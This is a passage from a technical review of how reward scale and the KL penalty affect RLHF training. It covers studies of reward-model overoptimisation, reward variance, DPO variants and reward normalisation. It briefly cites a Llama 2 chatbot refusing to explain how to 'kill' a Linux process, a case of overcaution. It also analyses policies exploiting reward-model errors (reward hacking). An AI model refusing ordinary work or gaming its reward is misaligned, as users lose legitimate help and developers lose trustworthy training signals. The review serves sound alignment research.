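| 3 | 8.13 | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 8.14 | 1.50 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 7.96 | 1.48 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 7.58 | 1.45 | −0.16 |

Without a penalty, training collapsed, and the model ended up worse than it started on the scores it was trained to raise. In overoptimisation, the training reward would have kept rising. Results barely change between λ = 1 and λ = 10, and even λ = 20 keeps about 70% of the best gain in visual quality. The exact solution would change far more over that range. This may be partly because training was short, with the best model typically appearing after 3,000 to 4,000 training samples. The penalty also covers only the relative probabilities of eight candidate videos, and the method divides the rewards in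 each group by their standard deviation, so a λ of 5 here has no direct equivalent in language-model training.

*Learning When to Plan* (2025), a study of language models as game-playing agents, found a narrower tolerance. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on Crafter, a survival game, for 200,000 steps at each of five values of λ. Performance was similar from 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.05 the agent settled into planning only once, at the start of each game. At 0.3 it stayed so close to the reference policy that it didn't learn to avoid invalid actions. Changing λ by a factor of six was thus enough to produce two different failures, though the reward came from the game rather than from human comparisons.

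*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests RLHF on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With a well-chosen weight λ on the KL penalty, the KL divergence grew at first and then rose only slowly. The outcome was sensitive to λ, but the penalty gave reliable control. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably while drifting only a little from its reference, so the right amount of drift for one model may not suit another. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness, as in soft actor-critic, gave fragile results across model sizes. This makes sense for text, because the bonus pushes the policy towards making all strings of words equally likely, and almost all of them are gibberish.

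Other experiments vary λ to obtain policies at different distances from the reference. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does so for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful and harmless dialogue. It compares PPO with a method that learns action values, and the two reach similar reward-model scores at the same KL divergence. These scores are proxy rewards, so the comparison can't show which distance is best for readers.

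Differences between neighbouring settings in any of these sweeps may be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly. Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so the gap between 8.13 and 8.14 is not evidence of a real difference. The collapse at λ = 0 is harder to dismiss because it is much larger.

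### Why a larger scale leads to overoptimisation

A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data. A larger reward scale moves the trained policy towards these responses when their proxy reward is high.

Suppose the running example has a third response, C, which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples. A has a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and B has a reward of 0. C is a bad response with a ground-truth reward of −5, but the reward model was trained on nothing like it and gives it +5. The table shows the optimal policy at λ = 1, with both averages in the original units.

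| Reward multiplied by | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 47% | 3.52 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 94% | 4.82 | −4.54 |

The reward model's preference accuracy is the same in every row. Whether its mistake about C is harmless or ruins the policy depends only on the scale.

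Xiong and colleagues give a general version of this by splitting the trained policy's shortfall into several parts. One part is the reward model's average overestimate on the trained policy's own responses. It is hard to control because the same training data determine both the reward model's errors and the policy trained to maximize its rewards.

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels. They then trained a policy with PPO against each proxy and tracked the ground-truth reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in ground-truth reward closely followed

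gain = d·(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. The gain rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks were higher and further out.

This formula shows roughly how much a wrong scale reduces the gain. If rewards are normally distributed, doubling the scale doubles d at the optimum. A policy at half the peak distance has 85% of the greatest possible gain, while one at twice the peak distance has 61%. At four times the peak distance, the policy is worse than the initial one by about one and a half times the peak gain. A scale that is too large is therefore more dangerous than one that is too small by the same factor. The exact percentages are only rough, because the calculation combines an idealised optimum with a curve fitted to real training runs.

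Gao and colleagues also varied λ, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The ground-truth reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on λ. A larger λ made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but not the ground-truth reward. If this holds generally, a wrong reward scale does no lasting damage as long as developers stop at the right distance, which is the idea behind controllers that adjust λ during training. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

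Random error in the proxy alone doesn't explain why the ground-truth reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy is the ground truth plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the ground truth on average, though by less than the proxy reward rises. A decline requires something like response C, where the relationship between the two rewards no longer holds far from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has learned to reward longer answers and continues to do so after extra length stops helping.

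A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. In the same experiments, picking the best of n sampled responses peaked at a much smaller KL divergence than PPO did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO that train without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the ground truth, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

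### How much drift the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their theoretical model, ground-truth rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation v. A policy that has seen M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most

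v·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2qM))),

where q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first part of the limit, v·√(2K), is exactly the gain of the optimal policy for normal rewards. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2qM suit the prompt, and the labels provide no information about the rest. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about v·√(2·ln n) above the mean. Drift beyond a KL divergence of roughly ln(qM) therefore guarantees no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

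Because of the logarithm, this limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With q = 1, it is about 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. For normally distributed rewards, the corresponding values of λ are 0.27v and 0.19v. Having 500 times as much data would justify lowering λ by less than a third, whereas doubling the reward scale doubles v and calls for doubling λ. These values are only a rough guide because they come from an upper bound, but they suggest that a mistake about scale can easily matter more than the size of the dataset.

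Noisy labels leave the upper limit unchanged but reduce the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee. The reduction depends only on s/v, the ratio of the label temperature to the spread of the rewards. In one step of their proof, a single label chooses between two random responses. The expected gain from this choice is 0.56v with perfect labels, 0.36v when s equals v, and 0.12v when s is four times v.

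Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest ground-truth reward reached with any amount of optimisation. This peak grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence is therefore much stronger for very slow growth than for the specific form √(ln M).

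The experiments provide less evidence about noise and scale. They compared perfect labels with a single noise level, at which about a third of the labels changed, so they don't show how the gain varies with s/v. Recording the peak for each proxy amounts to choosing its best scale every time, which hides the harm done by a bad one. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They either picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled responses or reweighted the samples according to the exact solution, which leaves out the effects of Adam, the value function and clipping on a real run.

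## Why can the best-fitting reward model give a worse policy?

Developers usually test reward models on held-out comparisons and keep the one with the lowest loss or the highest preference accuracy. But policy training depends on the size of the reward gaps, and only on gaps between responses that the policy produces. A reward model can therefore do well on the test and still produce a poor policy.

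Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A (good), B (fair) and C (bad). The reference policy produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. The held-out comparisons include each pair equally often, and the annotators always choose the better response. Two reward models, X and Y, score the responses as follows.

| Reward model | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Preference accuracy | Average loss | Share of A in the optimal policy at λ = 1 |
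|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 100% | 0.246 | 52% |
| Y | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 67% | 0.337 | 88% |

X has better accuracy and loss than Y, but it hardly changes the policy because its large reward gaps all involve C, which the policy almost never produces. Y ranks B and C in the wrong order, but this does no harm while C remains so rare.

Rescaling can't fix a reward model whose gaps are large on the wrong prompts, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor. Multiplying X's rewards by 20 would raise the gap between A and B to 2 and solve the problem for this prompt, but it would also raise a gap of 2 on another prompt to 40.

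### Objective mismatch

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this kind of problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Developers train the prediction model to be accurate, but the most accurate model doesn't always earn the agent the most reward.

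In RLHF, any two of the reward model, the policy and the evaluations of the finished system can be mismatched. Developers train the reward model to agree with a fixed set of comparisons, which may not represent what users want. Even a reward model that agrees with the comparisons may be an unsuitable target for policy training. Developers often take a rising reward during policy training as a sign of improvement, but performance on the evaluations may not rise with it.

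Scale is part of this last problem, the link between the reward model and the policy. Lambert and Calandra describe how scale comes to matter, though they don't analyse it. Developers train the reward model as a classifier that separates chosen from rejected responses. They then use its raw output as the reward, without converting it to a probability, so the size of that output begins to matter.

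The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. One of its examples is a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it treated the process as a living creature. Such a fault could come from the comparisons, the reward model or the policy training, so it isn't evidence about reward scale in particular.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

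Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more specific result about the link between reward model and policy. It concerns the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

Var(r) = E[(r(x,y) − E[r(x,y′)])²],

where y and y′ are responses sampled from the policy. The variance also equals half the average squared reward gap between two independently sampled responses. It therefore measures how strongly the reward model separates the responses that the policy is likely to produce. In the example above, it is about 0.0025 for X and 1 for Y. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c² and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

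Low variance makes the gradient small. The gradient of the average reward is the covariance between the reward and ∇log π(y|x), the direction that makes response y more probable. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ √Var(r) · √E[‖∇log π(y|x)‖²].

The second factor depends on the policy's network, not on the reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the start of training because the policy still equals the reference policy.

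A small gradient at the start doesn't rule out fast progress, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound leaves out factors that depend on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network. It holds for the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy reward, because no average can change much while the policy barely moves.

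Under this bound, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The actual slowdown can be larger. If developers divide every reward by the same number and use no KL penalty, training with very small, plain gradient steps takes exactly that many times as long. Dividing rewards by about 32 cuts their variance by a factor of 1,000 and makes training take about 32 times as long.

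An accurate reward model can still produce rewards with low variance. The proof uses a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce, much as X does. Training becomes arbitrarily slow as these rewards get closer together. A second reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others. The policy learns to produce that response in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the response's initial probability.

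Razin and colleagues prove this comparison for a policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every response, which no language model does. All their theorems also assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples.

Another theorem shows that different policies can need different reward models. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to response D, another gives a high reward only to response E, and both responses are good. A policy that sometimes produces D but almost never E learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces E but almost never D, so no single ranking of the two reward models is right for both policies.

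Some methods, such as best-of-n sampling, use only the ranking of responses. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so neither the reward scale nor the variance affects which one is kept. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### Testing variance against accuracy

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They set aside 80% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and ranked responses, for reward models and relabeled it with ArmoRM. They used the remaining prompts to train the policy. The initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had first trained on example answers.

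They trained five reward models, each with a different share of prompts (100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%) for which the comparisons were between responses sampled from the initial policy. For the other prompts, they used the responses in UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the responses' ground-truth rewards without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance.

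| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

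Before training any policy, they put all the rewards on a common scale. The variances in the table therefore differ because the reward models spread their rewards differently, not because they use different units. Rescaling would also leave a difference in the example with X and Y. If each model's three rewards were divided by their standard deviation, the gap between A and B would still be only 0.07 for X, compared with 2.2 for Y.

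They then trained policies with RLOO for six epochs (passes over the prompts), with three runs for each reward. After one epoch, the rise in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but left only small gaps between their rewards raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth.

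These correlations come from only six reward models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.83 is barely significant. The corresponding rank correlation, 0.71, is not significant, and −0.28 is no evidence that accuracy does harm.

The five learned reward models also rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses. Only the sixth model ranks differently on the two measures, and Razin and colleagues built it to do so. The experiment confirms that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this fault.

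Although the formula for the variance contains the reward scale, the experiment concerns how a reward model distributes its gaps at a fixed scale, so it does not show that developers can speed up training by multiplying the rewards. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends. Multiplying the rewards amplifies the sampling noise in the gradient as much as the useful signal, and an optimiser such as Adam cancels most of a common factor.

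In the short runs, the variance of the learned reward mattered more than its accuracy. With longer training on a learned reward, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of overoptimisation (reward hacking). Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given ground-truth reward at a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. Accuracy therefore matters more in long runs or when developers want to keep the policy close to the reference.

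### When accuracy predicts the outcome

Razin and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce better policies (Ivison et al., 2024; Chen et al., 2024; Wen et al., 2025). They add that the relationship varies with the set of reward models, and that the negative correlations in their own experiment are not a general rule.

Accuracy mattered more in their second experiment. They trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies on four public reward models, whose scores on the accuracy benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to also produce the largest rise in ground-truth reward. The most accurate reward model was not always the best either, and the best one differed between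 policies.

Accuracy is thus more useful for excluding poor reward models than for choosing among good ones. It is also more informative when developers measure it on the policy's own responses. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model with the worst accuracy on those responses had the best accuracy on UltraFeedback among the five learned models. Developers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances, since the comparison would otherwise favour whichever model produced the largest numbers.

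In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found large differences between policies whose reward models had similar accuracy. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it to compute the reward gap between the two responses in every training pair. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps, or on random subsets, and used each new model to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the responses annotators had chosen. The table shows how often the policy's answer won, with the best subset size for each method.

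| Policy | Before PPO | Reward model trained on all pairs | On a random subset | On pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44% | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 64% | 69% | 75% |

The Llama-2 reward models all ranked about the same share of held-out comparisons correctly, but filtering by gap raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. This is the average of σ(gap), where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so it depends on the reward scale. For a reward model that ranks 75% of comparisons correctly, calibrated accuracy rises from 56% when every gap has size 0.5 to 74% when every gap has size 4, even though gaps of 4 imply 98% confidence, far too much for a model with that accuracy. A rise in calibrated accuracy may therefore mean only that the rewards have become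 larger.

Larger rewards could explain part of the improvement, because they affect the optimal policy in the same way as a smaller KL coefficient. Cleaner labels could also have helped. In a sample of 512 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth with the largest gaps and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Filtering by gap therefore removed many labels that were probably wrong. The results show that accuracy doesn't always measure everything important about a reward model, but they don't isolate the effect of scale.

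Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for the filter is less convincing. With a single label, the loss on a pair differs from its average over many labels by (1 − p)·gap, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the chosen response. They treat p and the gap as independent when averaging the square of this error, and conclude that pairs with a high p have a small error. But in the Bradley–Terry model p = σ(gap), so a higher p comes with a larger gap, and the error grows until the gap reaches about 1.28 and then shrinks.

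### Training the reward model and the policy together

If the trouble comes from fitting the reward first and using it later, one remedy is to train the reward model and the policy together. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do so with two kinds of data, comparisons and demonstrations (examples of good answers). They choose the reward model's parameters θ to maximise

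w·L_demo(π_θ) + L_pref(r_θ),

where π_θ is the policy that maximises E[r_θ] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). L_pref measures how well the reward fits the comparisons, L_demo is the log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrations, and w is the weight on the demonstrations. This is a bilevel problem: to score a reward model, one first has to solve a second optimisation problem, the search for its best policy.

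Solving the inner problem completely at every step would take too much computation, so the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on the current reward, for example with PPO. It then updates the reward model to fit the comparisons better, raise the rewards of demonstrations, and lower the rewards of the current policy's responses. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, lowering the rewards of its responses can correct the error. The reward model is therefore trained on the policy's own responses, which the original comparisons may not cover.

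The benefit comes from the demonstrations. If w = 0, the outer problem is the usual fit to the comparisons, which doesn't depend on the policy. The two problems then separate, and the method becomes ordinary two-stage RLHF. Writing RLHF as a bilevel problem connects the stages only if some part of the outer objective depends on the policy.

The reward scale can still be chosen freely. Li and colleagues first use a single coefficient β both to divide the reward gap in the preference model and to weight the KL penalty, so s = λ = β. The comparisons determine gap/s and the optimal policy depends on gap/λ, so when s and λ are equal, changing β changes only the unit of the reward. In the two-stage version of the running example, where 90% of annotators prefer A, the policy's odds of A against B move from 1:1 to 9:1 whatever the value of β.

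That tie corresponds to a DPO coefficient of λ/s = 1, which developers may not want. In their algorithm's loss, Li and colleagues drop β from the preference model but keep it in the penalty. This sets s to 1 and leaves λ free, as in ordinary RLHF, so their method has the usual scale setting plus the new weight w.

Demonstrations could in principle supply the missing information about scale. If the people who write them behave like the optimal policy in the formula, the demonstrations determine gap/λ and the comparisons determine gap/s. Suppose demonstrators write A nine times as often as B, the reference policy produces them equally often, and 75% of annotators prefer A. Then gap/λ = ln 9 and gap/s = ln 3, so λ/s = 0.5. Li and colleagues fix the coefficient instead of estimating it this way. An estimate would depend on the doubtful assumption that demonstrators choose answers with exactly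 the probabilities the formula gives.

Joint training can also avoid counting the same preference twice. Suppose the demonstrations and the comparisons each imply odds of 9:1 for A. In the standard pipeline, imitating the demonstrations first moves the policy to 9:1, and training on the reward then multiplies those odds by nine, giving 81:1. Li and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the problem, the joint method instead averages the two policies that the datasets imply, with weights that depend on the amount of data, so the odds here stay at 9:1. This fits their observation that the jointly trained policy stayed closer to the initial policy than the RLHF policy did.

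In experiments on HH-RLHF with Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the joint method eventually scored higher than two-stage RLHF, as judged by a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. With Mistral-7B, it also did better than RLHF and DPO on six general benchmarks. The jointly trained reward model scored higher on RewardBench too, so here better accuracy accompanied a better policy. But the methods differ in how they use the demonstrations, how far the policy moves and how often the reward model changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to a better choice of scale. The reported ablation shows that the method tolerates different values of w, the weight on the demonstrations, but doesn't test its sensitivity to λ.

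### Does DPO remove the mismatch?

DPO goes further than joint training by using one set of parameters for both the reward and the policy. Lambert and Calandra consider this a way to reduce the mismatch between the two, but they note that it makes each harder to study separately and does not solve the problems of data and evaluation. Developers also still have to choose a scale setting, β, which is the ratio of λ to s.

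Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF pursue the same objective. Let d be the logarithm of a policy's odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one. The exact solution for RLHF gives

d* = d_ref + gap/λ,

where d_ref is the value for the reference policy. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if d* is positive for every pair, which requires d_ref > −gap/λ. In other words, the optimal RLHF policy must itself be more likely to produce the response that annotators preferred.

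This condition can fail. Suppose the reference policy produces A once for every 99 times it produces B, and 90% of annotators prefer A. At λ = s = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by nine, from 1:99 to 1:11, so it still produces B far more often. The odds would favour A only if λ were below about 0.48 or, equivalently, if the rewards were multiplied by more than about 2.1.

However, DPO and RLHF still agree when the condition fails. In this example, with many annotators voting nine to one, the DPO loss is lowest at odds of 1:11, which is also the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's algebraic substitution is valid whether d* is positive or negative. They argue that the methods differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as d increases, so its optimum is infinite. That is true with one label per pair, but it is equally true where the condition holds, and the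 loss for an ordinary reward model also has no minimum with one label per pair. The condition identifies the pairs on which the optimum shared by both methods still favours the rejected response.

Such pairs may be common. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends on the reward scale. In that dataset, gap/β averaged only 0.20, so the average reward gap was 0.02, while d_ref had a standard deviation of about 47. With s = 1, a gap of 0.02 implies that annotators choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the rewards are probably on a smaller scale than the preference model assumes. If every gap were 100 times the current average and d_ref were normally distributed, the share of violations would fall to about 30%.

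To push the policy towards the chosen response in these cases, they propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(β·Δ − m), with m = γ·(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)),

where Δ is the log-ratio margin and γ is a new coefficient. The policy must now exceed the extra margin m to reach the same loss. Taken literally, m would be astronomically large for a long response, whose probability is tiny, so a practical version has to rescale these probabilities in some way.

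CPO did slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, with a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% against 25.1%. The gap was much larger, 27.6% against 17.2% with a newer judge model, when Yang and colleagues worsened the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. This supports the practical concern about poor reference policies, although the claimed failure of equivalence doesn't follow.

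CPO keeps the scale setting β and adds a coefficient, γ, that also needs tuning. In a sweep on AlpacaEval 2, raising γ from 0.15 to 0.20 increased the length-corrected win rate from 26.3% to 32.6%.

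## Does normalising or bounding the reward remove the sensitivity?

Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the standard deviation of the rewards by c, so dividing the rewards by their standard deviation cancels c. Most RLHF code includes some version of this step. The versions differ in which rewards they use to compute the standard deviation, and in whether the reward already includes the KL penalty when they divide it. Some versions remove the effect of c completely, while others leave it unchanged.

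### Standardising on a calibration set

When Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human comparisons in 2017, they rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues carried the practice over to language models in 2019. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, describe the usual form. Before training the policy, developers score a calibration set, such as the responses in the preference data. They compute the mean m and standard deviation v of these rewards and replace every reward r with

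(r − m)/v.

The code then subtracts the KL penalty from the standardised reward.

Since m and v grow by the same factor as the rewards, the factor cancels. The KL coefficient is equivalent to λ·v on the raw reward scale. With a λ of 0.05, each nat of KL divergence must therefore add at least 0.05 standard deviations of reward, whichever reward model is used.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, show how much reward models trained with the same recipe can differ. They used Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each, to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. The rewards had an average standard deviation of 1.66 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.36 for 2.8 billion and 1.91 for 6.9 billion. The same λ is therefore about 1.4 times as strict for the 2.8-billion model as for the largest one.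 Standardising the rewards would remove this modest difference. The average reward varied more, at 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8 respectively.

Huang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but didn't rescale them. A shift alone doesn't change the optimal policy, but it matters here because the code gives any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1. On two sample posts, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a small model's pre-PPO summaries scores of −3.4 and −4.0, so a summary without an end marker would have scored higher than either.

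Standardising also makes the effect of a given λ depend on the calibration set. For reward model X from the previous section, dividing by the standard deviation over all three responses left a gap of 0.07 between A and B. If the calibration set contains only A and B, which make up almost all of the reference policy's output, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the raw gap of 0.1 becomes 2. At λ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.07 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

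### Running statistics and clipping

Some developers update the standard deviation during training instead. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) divided the rewards by a running standard deviation while training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with PPO. Training went much the same with and without the division, although Engstrom and colleagues had found reward scaling useful in earlier PPO work. The runs seem to have had no KL penalty, which Zheng and colleagues introduce in a later comparison. Without a penalty, little difference is expected, because Adam cancels most of the effect of multiplying all the rewards by the same factor.

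Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation changes the effective KL coefficient during training. Suppose the average reward climbs steadily from 0 to 6, while the rewards at any one time have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of all the rewards so far is 1 at the start and 2 at the end, because it also includes the climb. By the end, each point of raw reward counts half as much relative to the KL penalty, as if the developers had gradually doubled λ.

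Zheng and colleagues also subtracted the running mean and clipped the result to lie between −δ and δ. Clipping limits the influence of extreme rewards but makes the policy depend on δ. A larger δ let the policy move further and reach higher rewards late in training, but higher rewards didn't necessarily mean better answers in human evaluation. At δ = 0.3, one of the settings they tried, about 76% of normally distributed rewards hit a limit, so the policy learns little more than whether a response scored above or below average. Training at this setting was stable for a while, but the same warning signs of overoptimisation eventually appeared.

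A narrow limit on the reward also doesn't keep the policy close to the reference. At δ = 0.3, the largest possible gap between two rewards is 0.6, and with λ = 0.05 the optimal policy can still multiply the odds of one response against another by e¹², or about 163,000. Zheng and colleagues found that the KL penalty is critical for long runs. They recommend normalising and clipping the reward before subtracting the penalty.

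### Whitening after the penalty

Whitening subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. PPO code commonly whitens the advantages, which measure how much better each choice turned out than the value function predicted. The code normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantages, so they already include the penalty.

Suppose a batch contains one A and one B. A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, and both are 0 for B. The totals are −0.5 and 0. Whitening turns them into −1 and +1, and the update makes A less likely. If every reward doubles, the totals become 0.5 and 0, whitening turns them into +1 and −1, and the update makes A more likely. Whitening holds the size of the update constant but does not change the ratio of reward to penalty, so doubling the rewards still acts like halving λ.

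Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening, a step they trace to Ziegler and colleagues' code. The rewards include a KL penalty for each token and the reward model's score at the end, so whitening rescales both together. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference.

The formula suggests a possible reason for the shorter summaries. After dividing by the standard deviation d, the code adds the mean m back, so a token's reward r becomes

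(r − m)/d + m = r/d + m·(1 − 1/d).

The last term is the same for every token. In a batch of 30-token summaries that all score 4.5, with negligible penalties, m is 0.15 and d is about 0.81. The term then lowers each token's reward by about 0.036, so ten extra tokens lower the total by 0.36, compared with a rescaled score of about 5.6. This would favour short summaries unless the padding after a summary's end also received the term.

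Subtracting a constant is therefore harmless only when each response has one reward. Yin and colleagues had a similar problem when they split responses into short segments and rewarded each segment separately. They used PPO to train Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and compared four ways of normalising these rewards. The table gives the model's win rates with each method on two tests of chatbot answers.

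| Normalisation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| before PPO | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| none | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| one mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| mean and standard deviation of final segments | 20.3% | 29.2% |
| mean and standard deviation by position in the response | 31.1% | 34.0% |

Normalising every segment's reward with the same mean and standard deviation worked no better overall than leaving the rewards alone. Yin and colleagues say this is because responses often open with stock phrases, whose rewards have a different mean and spread from those of later phrases. Their preferred method uses a simple regression to estimate the mean and standard deviation at each position in the response. The improvement came from changing the segments' rewards relative to one another, which multiplying every reward by the same factor cannot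 do.

### Dividing by each prompt's own deviation

GRPO's advantage for each response is

(r − m)/d,

where m and d now cover only the responses sampled for the same prompt. The code adds a tiny constant to d to avoid dividing by zero. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by any positive number, even a different one for each prompt, leaves the advantages unchanged. The KL penalty is a separate term, so its ratio to the rescaled reward stays the same too.

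In this narrow sense, GRPO solves the problem of reward scale. However, it also changes the balance between prompts. Treating d as fixed, the direction of the update for one prompt is

(1/d)·∇E[r] − λ·∇KL = (1/d)·(∇E[r] − λ·d·∇KL).

The penalty therefore acts on the raw reward with a coefficient of λ·d. At λ = 0.5, this coefficient is 0.05 for a prompt with d = 0.1 and 1 for a prompt with d = 2. The penalty is twenty times as strong on the second prompt, although the developers chose a single λ.

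Suppose each prompt has two responses, A and B, which the reference policy produces equally often. The standard deviation of the reward is then half the gap between the two rewards, so standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 correspond to gaps of 0.2 and 4.

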